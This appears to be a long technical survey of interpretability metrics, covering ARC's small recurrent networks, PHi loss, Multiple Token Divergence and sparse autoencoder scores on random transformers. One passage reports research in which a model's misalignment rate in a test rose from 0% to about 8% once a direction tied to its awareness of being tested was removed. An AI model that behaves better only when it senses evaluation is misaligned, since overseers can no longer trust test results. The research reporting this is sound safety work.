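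Checking every region also becomes infeasible in larger networks. Sixteen ReLU units over ten steps have up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of activity. Most of these can't occur, but the number that can is probably still far larger than 13,824, the number of bits in 432 32-bit weights.

### What ARC understood in the larger networks

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to shorten the work. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. ARC describes this network as more or less fully understood, but with less confidence than for the 10-parameter network.

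In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of units that receive little from the rest. Units 2 and 4 form one such group. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, their updates are

u_2 ← ReLU(u_2 + u_4)

u_4 ← ReLU(x − u_2 − u_4)

Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous step, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, which is the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. Units 6 and 7 use these two values. Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number. Unit 6 holds the same difference but leaves the previous number out of the maximum.

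| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After the third input, unit 6 has the value 0.2 because the largest number other than 1.2 is 0.5, and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Unit 1 leaves out the number before 1.2 instead. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful here because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

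This accounts for five of the 16 units. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that do not separate into groups. ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, but that network needs 22 units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to it. The weights are only approximately whole numbers, and ARC did not calculate how the resulting errors build up. It therefore has no adequate estimate of the accuracy derived from the weights and considers the explanation incomplete.

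### An estimate that competes with sampling

In practice, ARC now uses a different standard from surprise accounting. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy that is at least as good as the one random sampling gives with the same amount of computation. The estimate must also be deduced from the network's structure. ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic".

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and deductive estimation with a function of n bits. A crude analysis predicts that the function's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A deductive estimator would return only 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason for the function to output 1 on the untested inputs too.

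This restriction is meant to help with rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find it. Someone who knows from the structure that the conditions are independent can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

Sampling is hard to beat even on a small network. If the true accuracy is p, the mean squared error from N random inputs is

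p(1 − p)/N

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3% from 1,000 inputs gives a typical error of about 0.67 percentage points. A guess of 95% would be off by only 0.3 points, with no explanation of the network. ARC therefore averages the error over many networks, either trained from different seeds or made by adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably. A fixed guess then fails because the estimate has to change with the weights. ARC has issued a public challenge to meet this standard on the 432-parameter network.

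One reader who took up the network modelled the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with the formula

a_n(δ) · M_t + b_n(δ) · max(S_t, 0)

M_t is the largest number so far, S_t is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. The fit had an R² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 on some subsets of the data. This would be an excellent result in most probing studies.

The formula still falls short of ARC's standard, as the reader acknowledged. Its coefficients came from recorded activations, so it summarises what the units did but doesn't derive it from the weights. It also leaves out most of the network, including how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which is the answer it has to give. The formula doesn't provide an estimate of the network's accuracy. A high R² is an average over inputs, and the network's mistakes may be concentrated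 where two numbers are almost equal and a small error in the fit matters most.

Another reader set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network was 100% accurate on these simplified inputs. Once the reader knew which units were active, the rest of the computation was linear and could be worked out from the weights. This analysis is closer to a deduction, but it can't explain why the network gets 4.7% of ordinary inputs wrong, because the network makes no mistakes on the simplified ones.

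### Progress during 2026

In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. He proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reached that target for a different kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes its input through a series of layers without recurrence or attention. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, describes a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.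 The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), proves that the method is more efficient than sampling for sufficiently wide networks.

These MLPs have about 330,000 weights, several hundred times as many as the recurrent network that ARC could not explain. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The MLPs were untrained, and in a wide network with random weights, the activations stay close to a normal distribution. Training can make particular higher-order correlations important, and the method would need a way to find which ones to track. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they apply the same weights at every step. ARC and AIcrowd, a host of machine-learning competitions, ran a public contest on estimates of this kind. The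 contest also used MLPs, which were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep in its second phase.

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, studied recurrent networks with two to four hidden units that add binary numbers one digit at a time. The network only has to remember whether to carry a 1. Anselmi proved that certain weights give the right answer for numbers of any length. The hidden states for "carry" and "no carry" stay in two regions with a gap between them, and each step maps these regions into their own interiors, so small errors can't accumulate.

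A proof of zero error is the strongest form of deductive accuracy estimate. But Anselmi used a special loss function that pushes the network towards such clean regions, and simplified the two-unit solutions by hand before proving them correct. The larger solutions came from symmetry arguments. Carrying one bit is also much simpler than comparing ten real numbers. The result shows that some small recurrent networks have an exact explanation, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one for the networks in AlgZoo.

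### Networks built to a known design

Researchers can start from an explanation and make a network that follows it. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which variable each part computes. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow chosen programs. During training, researchers swap activations between inputs and penalise the network if its output does not change as it should under the program. Planted features provide similar ground truth for sparse autoencoders.

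If a metric misses a variable that the compiler placed in a known location, the metric is flawed or was misapplied. A metric that finds the variable may still fail on an ordinarily trained network, where variables may not be arranged so tidily. A network trained to follow a program is closer to the usual case, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to follow a given program.

In AlgZoo, this objection is stronger for larger networks. At 10 parameters, the trained and hand-built networks share a design and differ mainly in their exact weights. At 432 parameters, where the task is to compare ten numbers, the hand-built network is more accurate than the trained one, has six more units and only partly matches it. A metric that passes a test on the hand-built network could still fail on the eleven units of the trained network that ARC has not explained.

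### Full understanding or practical usefulness

ARC argues that researchers probably need to be able to easily explain networks with a few hundred parameters before they can hope to explain a large language model completely. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of one would have to cover that ability. This is a good argument about complete explanations, but partial ones may still be useful.

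The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, away from complete reverse engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now judges methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a safety goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown a misalignment rate of 0% in one test. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction linked to the model's awareness of being tested, which they could do without a complete account of the model.

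Leo Gao defends the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly by arguing that knowing the mechanism helps when other evidence can't separate two hypotheses. For example, accuracy alone can't distinguish Clock from Pizza. Similarly, a proxy task can stop tracking the goal it stands for, and a good score would not reveal this. Success on such a task is evidence of predictive validity, but it doesn't establish what a metric measures.

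*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* traces the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition of success. ARC doesn't fit neatly on either side. Its standard is as measurable as any proxy task, and it doesn't require explanations that people can read. An explanation could be as large and opaque as the network itself, and might predict the accuracy perfectly without telling a researcher which units hold a memory. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

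An activation metric can be tested on a network that is only partly explained. In the 432-parameter network, we know from the weights, rather than from a probe, that units 2 and 4 track the running maximum. A metric meant to detect a running maximum should therefore detect it in those units. If it also gives a high score to one of the eleven unexplained units, we can't yet check whether that score is correct.

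## A measure of computation taken from small models to language models

A language model that recites a memorised software licence has less to work out than one that reads an unfamiliar program, even if it predicts both texts equally well. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) proposed measuring this difference with an activation metric called the prediction-of-hidden-states loss, or PHi loss. They tested it first on small networks with tasks of known complexity, then on a language model with 3 billion parameters.

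Next-token loss, the usual training loss, can't measure computation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is high for random text, where there is nothing to work out, and it can be low either because the model has memorised the text or because it has inferred a difficult rule.

### The bottleneck layer

A PHi layer sits between the lower and upper layers of a network. For each token, the lower layers produce a hidden state h_t. The PHi layer compresses it into a random code z_t, rebuilds a hidden state from the code, and passes only the rebuilt version upwards. It has three parts:

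- The encoder reads h_t and outputs a mean and a variance for each element of the code. These define a normal distribution called the posterior, q(z_t | h_t), from which the layer draws z_t.
- The decoder turns z_t back into a hidden state.
- The prior, p(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1)), is a prediction of the code made from the earlier codes alone.

The PHi loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

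L_PHi(t) = KL( q(z_t | h_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1)) )

It is zero if the earlier codes already predicted everything in the new one. For a code with a single element and normal distributions on both sides, the divergence is

KL = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / (2σ_p²) − 1/2

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 2 apart, the result is 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the means agree but the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.1, the result is still 1.8 nats, because the hidden state fixes the code much more precisely than the history did.

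Training minimises the sum of the next-token loss and the PHi loss. Unpredictable information in the code raises the PHi loss, so the layer should keep it only if it improves later predictions enough to offset the increase. This is an advantage over a probe, which can read past inputs from unit b of the two-unit memory network even though the output does not depend on that unit. In a PHi layer, training would not favour keeping b because it does not improve predictions.

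The score for a whole text is the average over its tokens. In the small networks, Herrmann and colleagues also averaged the divergence over the 768 elements of the code rather than summing it. One nat of next-token loss therefore weighs as much as 768 nats of information in the code, so the bottleneck is looser than it would be under the formula as written. Raw scores from networks with codes of different sizes are not on the same scale.

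### Memorised and random text as controls

The first test used a two-layer LSTM and a 12-layer transformer, with ten runs and a mixture of four tasks. Two of the tasks used random automata, a setup from *In-Context Language Learning* (2024). An automaton is a set of states joined by directed edges, each labelled with a token. To generate text, a program starts in a random state, follows a random outgoing edge, writes down that edge's token and repeats. Each training sequence contains 10 to 20 such texts from one automaton.

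| Task | What the network has to do | Next-token loss | PHi loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed strings of tokens | Recite them from memory | Low | Low |
| Ten fixed automata | Recognise which one it is | Low | Low |
| A new automaton each time | Infer its states and edges | Intermediate | High |
| Random tokens | Nothing | Highest | Low |

Both architectures gave this pattern. The memorised and random sequences are the decisive controls because their next-token losses are at opposite extremes. A metric that only tracked surprise would be highest on random sequences, and one that only tracked successful prediction would be highest on memorised ones. Both tasks serve as null baselines within a trained network, since the network has little to work out in either. Herrmann and colleagues did not report scores for untrained networks.

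A metric could still pass just by peaking at intermediate next-token loss, whatever the cause. The fixed automata make this less likely because they generate the same kind of text as the new ones, and the main difference is that the network is familiar with them. But the network also predicts familiar automata better, so a stricter test has to compare texts with equal next-token loss.

### The description length of an automaton

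For that test, Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer only on new automata and asked whether more complex ones gave higher scores. Their ground truth was the number of bits needed to write the automaton down. If automaton A has n states and m edges, and uses v of V possible tokens, its description length is

C(A) = log₂(V choose v) + m(2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

The first term specifies which tokens the automaton uses. Each edge then needs log₂ n bits for the state it leaves, log₂ n for the state it enters and log₂ v for its token.

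An automaton with 5 states and 10 edges that uses 4 of 20 possible tokens has a description length of about 79 bits. There are 4,845 ways to choose the tokens, which takes 12.2 bits. Each edge takes 2.32 bits for its start state, 2.32 for its end state and 2 for its token, so the ten edges take 66.4 bits. The automata in the experiment had 3 to 12 states, one to four edges per state and 4 to 18 tokens, which allows description lengths from about 27 to 544 bits.

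This description could be shorter, because listing the edges in another order or renumbering the states gives the same automaton. A code that avoided this redundancy could save up to 29 of the 79 bits. The redundancy matters little for a correlation as long as the formula puts the automata in roughly the right order. A more serious limitation is that C(A) measures how much there is to infer in the task, not how much a network has inferred. A network that picked up only the most common pairs of tokens would get the same value as one that inferred the whole automaton.

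More complex automata also tend to produce less predictable text, so PHi loss might correlate with complexity only because it follows next-token loss. A partial correlation corrects for this. For a score x, a target y and a third variable z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose a score correlates at 0.9 with next-token loss, and the loss correlates at 0.4 with complexity. The score would then correlate at 0.36 with complexity even if it contained no information about complexity beyond what the loss provides. The formula gives 0 in this case, because 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.

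On 1,000 unfamiliar automata, the partial correlation between PHi loss and description length was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.43). Partial correlation removes only linear effects, so the researchers also sorted individual tokens into bins by next-token loss. In every bin, more complex automata had higher PHi loss. This is good evidence that PHi loss does more than peak at intermediate next-token loss.

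This result is weaker evidence that PHi loss measures computation. Description length grows with the number of edges and tokens, but so do simpler quantities, such as the number of different token pairs in the text. The published tests do not compare PHi loss with any such count. The LSTM was not part of this test either, and the confidence interval reflects variation among automata rather than among trained networks.

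### From automata to Llama

To test a large model, Herrmann and colleagues froze the weights of Llama 3.2 3B and trained a PHi layer at each of 14 positions, after every second layer from 2 to 28. Unlike the small networks, Llama had not been trained with the bottleneck from the start, or with the extra loss term that helped keep the bottleneck working.

When the PHi layer was placed early in the model, next-token loss rose sharply and PHi loss was very low. The researchers think the likely explanation is posterior collapse, which *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines as the posterior becoming identical to the prior for every input. The code then carries no information about the input, and the KL divergence is zero. A low PHi loss can therefore mean either that a text is easy to process or that the bottleneck has stopped working, and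 researchers have to check next-token loss to tell which.

They then compared five kinds of text. Three were meant to be boring: trivial tasks such as writing the numbers from 1 to 50 in Spanish, well-known software licences, and text with its words shuffled. Two were meant to be interesting: little-known literature and a private code base, both presumably absent from Llama's training data. With the PHi layer placed after layers 18 to 24, literature and code had higher PHi losses than the other texts, while next-token loss showed no such pattern. But these categories rest on intuition, because nobody can calculate the description length of a novel relative to what Llama has already learned.

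The MATH dataset contains mathematics problems, each with a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 and a written solution. After controlling for next-token loss, the correlation between PHi loss on these solutions and problem difficulty was 0.079, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.09.

Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of the remaining variance that the score explains, which is about 14% for the automata and 0.6% for the mathematics problems. If the values were normally distributed, the case with the higher adjusted PHi loss in a random pair would be the more complex or difficult one about 62% of the time for automata and 52.5% for mathematics problems. The narrow interval shows that the relationship in Llama is unlikely to be zero, but the relationship is too weak to predict much about the difficulty of any single problem.

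Some of the drop may come from the difficulty ratings, which are cruder than an exact description length. Random error in a target multiplies a correlation by the square root of the target's reliability. This alone would reduce 0.37 to 0.079 only if the ratings had a reliability of about 0.05, which would make them almost entirely noise. That is implausible, so random error can't be the whole explanation. Difficulty also differs from description length, since a problem can be hard because it needs one unusual idea. And Llama was reading someone else's solution, which may take less work than finding one.

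The closest comparison with the small transformer is a test in which Llama received text from automata. With the PHi layer placed after layer 20, more complex automata gave higher PHi loss in most of the bins. Herrmann and colleagues did not give a correlation for this test, so we can't tell how much of the fall in correlation from 0.37 to 0.079 comes from the change of model and how much from the change of target.

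### Choosing the layers by the result

Herrmann and colleagues concentrated on layers 18 to 24 because the bottleneck had not collapsed there and the differences between the five kinds of text were largest. The first reason is sound, because next-token loss reveals a collapse whether or not literature is more interesting than a licence. The second weakens the comparison of the five texts, because the researchers used that same comparison to pick the layers. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use a result to select part of their data and then test that result on the same data.

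If PHi loss ranked the five kinds of text at random, literature and code would take the top two places one time in ten. With 14 independent positions, the chance that at least one would rank them this way is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%. The true chance is lower because nearby layers give similar scores. That similarity also means that the agreement among layers 18 to 24 doesn't count as several independent confirmations.

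Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of such choices in models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They probed every stage of each model and selected the best one in two ways, by its test score and by its score on separate validation data. Selecting by test score raised the selected stage's test score by an average of 0.034, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, it also changed whether the selected stage scored above or below the output stage. They recommend choosing the stage on validation data and scoring it once on the test data.

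The mathematics test in Llama comes close to this procedure, because the researchers had picked the layers using other texts. The correlation was also positive at every layer they tested. Circular selection therefore mainly affects the comparison of the five texts and doesn't explain the 0.079. But anyone who applies PHi loss to a new model has to choose a position again. If they choose the one that best separates texts they already consider interesting from other texts, they can't use that separation as evidence that the metric works in the new model.

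### Repeated random text

The researchers also report a counterexample to their metric: copying a random string, which is not interesting computation under most definitions. They trained networks on an additional task in which every string of random tokens appears twice. A network can predict the second copy almost perfectly, but only if information about the first copy passes through the bottleneck, and this raises the PHi loss. In the transformer, the score for copying was relatively high, though well below the score for new automata.

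The metric has this problem because a random string can take as many bits to describe as an automaton. A string of 18 tokens drawn at random from 20 possible ones contains 18 × log₂ 20 ≈ 78 bits, about as much as the automaton in the earlier example. A network that has to retain the string carries roughly as much information as one that has to retain the automaton, although inferring the automaton takes more work. PHi loss is therefore closer to a measure of the new information a network keeps for later predictions. Random text that appears only once scores low because no later prediction depends on it.

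Copying may also account for some of the high scores for literature and code in the Llama results, since novels repeat the names of their characters and programs repeat the names of their variables.

The LSTM did not show the effect, probably because LSTMs are bad at copying. Someone who tested the metric only on the small recurrent network would have missed the flaw, because it appears only in networks that can do the task.

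### Multiple Token Divergence

In December 2025, an overlapping team proposed a replacement. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, list several practical problems with PHi loss: the noisy bottleneck can harm the model, its training can be unstable, and the results depend heavily on where it sits. Their new metric leaves the model's main path alone. It uses a small additional module, typically a single transformer block, that tries to predict the same next token as the full model. The module can use the full model's hidden state from the previous step, but not the one from the current step. Multiple Token Divergence (MTD) is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

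L_MTD(t) = KL( π_full ‖ π_shallow )

If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% while the shallow module gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the two predictions are identical, the divergence is 0. The reasoning is that a prediction did not need the model's full depth if the shallow module gives the same one.

The team trained 12-layer transformers with eight seeds for each version of the metrics and repeated the earlier tests, including copying. When the shallow module could see the latest token, MTD was high for new automata and low for the other four tasks, so it avoids the counterexample to PHi loss. Its partial correlation with description length was 0.524, which corresponds to 27% of the remaining variance.

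MTD failed when the module could not see the latest token. It was high for the ten memorised automata as well as for new ones, and its partial correlation with description length was negative. Recognising one of ten known automata requires only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but those bits can change the prediction completely. Without the control task, the high score for new automata would have made this version look successful.

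Showing the module the latest token should remove the surprise of the token itself and leave only the computation. The same reasoning applies to PHi loss, but giving the PHi prior the latest token did not improve its results. This reasoning alone is therefore not enough to predict which version works best. The correlation of 0.524 is the highest among the four versions tested.

Herrmann and colleagues used MiMo-7B as their large model. It comes with a suitable prediction module, so they didn't need to choose a layer. On the written solutions in MATH, MTD correlated with difficulty at 0.179, or 0.162 after controlling for next-token loss. The second figure corresponds to 2.6% of the remaining variance, compared with 0.6% for PHi loss in Llama and 27% for automata. Next-token loss alone correlated more strongly with difficulty, at −0.249, meaning that solutions to harder problems tended to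 be easier for the model to predict.

MTD also depends on how powerful the shallow module is. A very powerful module would match the full model everywhere, and a very weak one would miss simple patterns, which would then count as computation. To test how much this matters, the team trained modules of one, two and three blocks for another model, Mistral 7B. The average divergence fell from 0.553 to 0.429 as the module grew, but the correlations with difficulty hardly changed.

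### Correct answers and opposite signs

Both studies also tested whether the metric predicts correct answers. The researchers had a model write several solutions to each problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and used the metric to pick one from each pair. Random guessing would be right half the time. The correct solution more often had the higher PHi loss in Llama and the lower MTD in MiMo-7B.

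| Rule for picking a solution (MiMo-7B, MATH) | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Lower MTD | 67.1% |
| Lower next-token loss | 73.3% |
| Both lower, counting only pairs where the two rules agree | 80.4% |

Next-token loss did better than MTD. The 80.4% covers only the pairs on which the rules agree, so it can't be compared fairly with the other two percentages. The three percentages imply that the rules agree on about 66% of the pairs and that next-token loss is right on about 59% of the rest. MTD is therefore more useful for showing which picks to trust than for overruling next-token loss.

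Mistral 7B had the same sign as MiMo-7B, with lower MTD picking the correct MATH solution 57 to 58% of the time. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to MiMo-7B. But the comparison with Llama changes both the metric and the model:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | MiMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PHi loss | Higher in correct solutions | Not tested |
| MTD | Not tested | Lower in correct solutions |

A crossed experiment would apply both metrics to both models on the same problems, adding the two missing combinations. If PHi loss is higher in correct solutions in both models and MTD is lower in both, the metrics measure different things. If the sign of the difference between correct and incorrect solutions depends on the model instead, the reversal comes from how the models reason. The experiment needs only modest compute. Training a shallow module for Mistral 7B took about 9 to 11 hours on one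 consumer graphics card, and the same could be done for Llama. For MiMo-7B, the researchers would have to choose the position of the PHi layer before looking at which solutions are correct.

Herrmann and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning, so their more laborious solutions are more often correct, while others overcomplicate it. This fits a result from Llama: among pairs where the solution with the lower next-token loss was wrong, correct solutions tended to have higher PHi loss on difficult MATH problems but not on easy ones. If the same problems are easier for MiMo-7B, the relationship could change even if the two models don't differ in their general reasoning style.

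In other work, the sign of the correlation with accuracy changed even though the metric stayed the same. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of tokens for which a model's prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of its layers, and compared this share with accuracy in eight model settings on four benchmarks. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. For one model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it was 0.911 on one set of competition problems and −0.657 on another. Each correlation was computed from only five groups of solutions, and with five points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative value may be noise.

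The explanation from Herrmann and colleagues would be easier to test if researchers used it to predict in advance whether a model's correct solutions score higher or lower than its wrong ones. For example, they could base the prediction on whether the wrong solutions tend to skip necessary steps or add unnecessary ones. Until someone does this, the explanation is compatible with either result, and a link between scores and correct answers can't confirm that either metric measures computation.

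## Sparse autoencoder scores on trained and random transformers

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of items in its dictionary, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore use automatic scores to judge whether the items are meaningful and to compare SAEs. Several groups have tested these scores on transformers with random weights and on artificial activations built from features the researchers chose.

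### How an SAE gets its scores

An SAE takes in an activation vector a, such as the residual stream at one token, and rebuilds it in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has many more entries than a, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction â. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖². To keep z sparse, some SAEs add a penalty on the magnitude of its entries to the loss, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries for each token. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation.

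Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. A language model writes the description after reading the passages on which the latent is most active, then uses it to judge which new passages activate the latent. In a version called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

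### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

| Version | Token vectors (embeddings) | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
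| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and kept 32 of them active per token. They were trained on 100 million tokens of text. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described and scored 100 randomly chosen latents.

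The noise control scored near 0.5, as expected. It gives the same word a different vector each time, so the latents have no stable connection to the text. The randomized models scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, and in Pythia-6.9B their curves overlapped with the trained model's. Results for explained variance were broadly similar. Researchers also often measure how much a model's next-token loss rises when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. This measure is meaningless for a random model, which predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

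The interpretability score was also insensitive to differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token. These explained clearly less variance than the standard SAEs, but their interpretability scores were similar.

Each score comes from only 100 latents, and the researchers repeated the runs with several seeds only for the smallest model. At the larger sizes, the experiment rules out a large difference between trained and random models, but it can't show that their scores are equal.

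### The gap narrows as models grow

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Randomized versions of Pythia-70M also scored relatively low, but Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed at larger sizes. Someone who validated the score on a one-layer network would have correctly concluded that it detects the effect of training in that network, but the same conclusion would be wrong for Pythia-6.9B.

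The one-layer study used a different version of the score, based on rank correlation, which may explain part of the contrast with its results. This difference can't explain the trend within the Pythia models, which were all scored the same way.

The AUC rose with model size in every version except the noise control. The dictionary also grew with the model, from 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M to 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B, and Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to describe. But when they enlarged the dictionary eightfold on Pythia-160M alone, the scores hardly changed, so dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain the rise.

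The width of the model may also matter because random token vectors overlap less in a wider model, which could make it easier for an SAE to give each token its own latent. The cosine similarity between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.044 in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B. Testing whether width has this effect would require changing it while keeping everything else fixed.

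### What an SAE finds in a random transformer

One latent from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. According to its description, the word often refers to written documents. Another model can easily use such a description to predict where the latent is active, even though the network has learned nothing.

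Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of all possible words and topics, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Ds, where s is a list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

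Wx = (WD)s

The output is a combination of the same few features, with new directions WD, so an SAE can still look for them.

The second explanation is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. To test this, the researchers passed artificial inputs through a small random network with one hidden layer. Some inputs combined a few of 512 features in 256 dimensions, and others were Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to represent the structured inputs than the noise. This difference was much smaller after the inputs had passed through the network, so even the noise then looked fairly sparse. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more in transformers.

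The noise control helps a little here, because it had trained weights but its descriptions predicted nothing. A description of the text can match any sparse structure a network creates only if each word enters the network in a consistent form.

An SAE's descriptions of a random transformer may still be correct, as Heap and colleagues accept. A random transformer does keep "papers" apart from other words, so an SAE that finds this separation describes the network accurately. The score can therefore be a valid measure of how well a description fits a latent without being valid evidence that the model learned or computes the concept. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, need not be sparse in the input, so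 random layers have less to preserve.

### Token entropy

The latents of trained and random models do differ in the range of words that activate them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its most active passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

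In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, because its latents were active on unrelated words. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a latent represents something abstract.

The two scores are more informative together. In the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, the more words a latent responded to, the less accurately its description predicted its activations. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for learned concepts, but they can't be identified from an average over all latents. A latent with low entropy can also reflect learning. For example, a latent that is active on "bank" only when the text is about rivers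 has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also randomize part of the SAE instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three restricted SAEs for the trained model Gemma-2-2B. One had a fixed random decoder, so its latents could not learn their directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so it could learn little about when its latents should be active. The third could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

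| Score | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A fully trained SAE therefore gains little on these scores from the parts that the handicapped SAEs can't learn. But all three handicapped SAEs still learn something. With a cosine of 0.8, 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) is still free to change, and the SAEs with one fixed part can train the other. So the comparison doesn't show that an SAE that has learned nothing would score as well.

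Korznikov and colleagues also observed that decoder directions stay near their random starting points during ordinary training. This is consistent with McCann's separately trained SAEs having closely matching dictionaries.

### Noise and discriminating power

Developers of new SAE designs usually compare them on a collection of scores called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its evaluations. Besides automated interpretability and a test of editing facts, they include two forms of sparse probing, in which a probe predicts a concept from a few latents. The other two remove latents:

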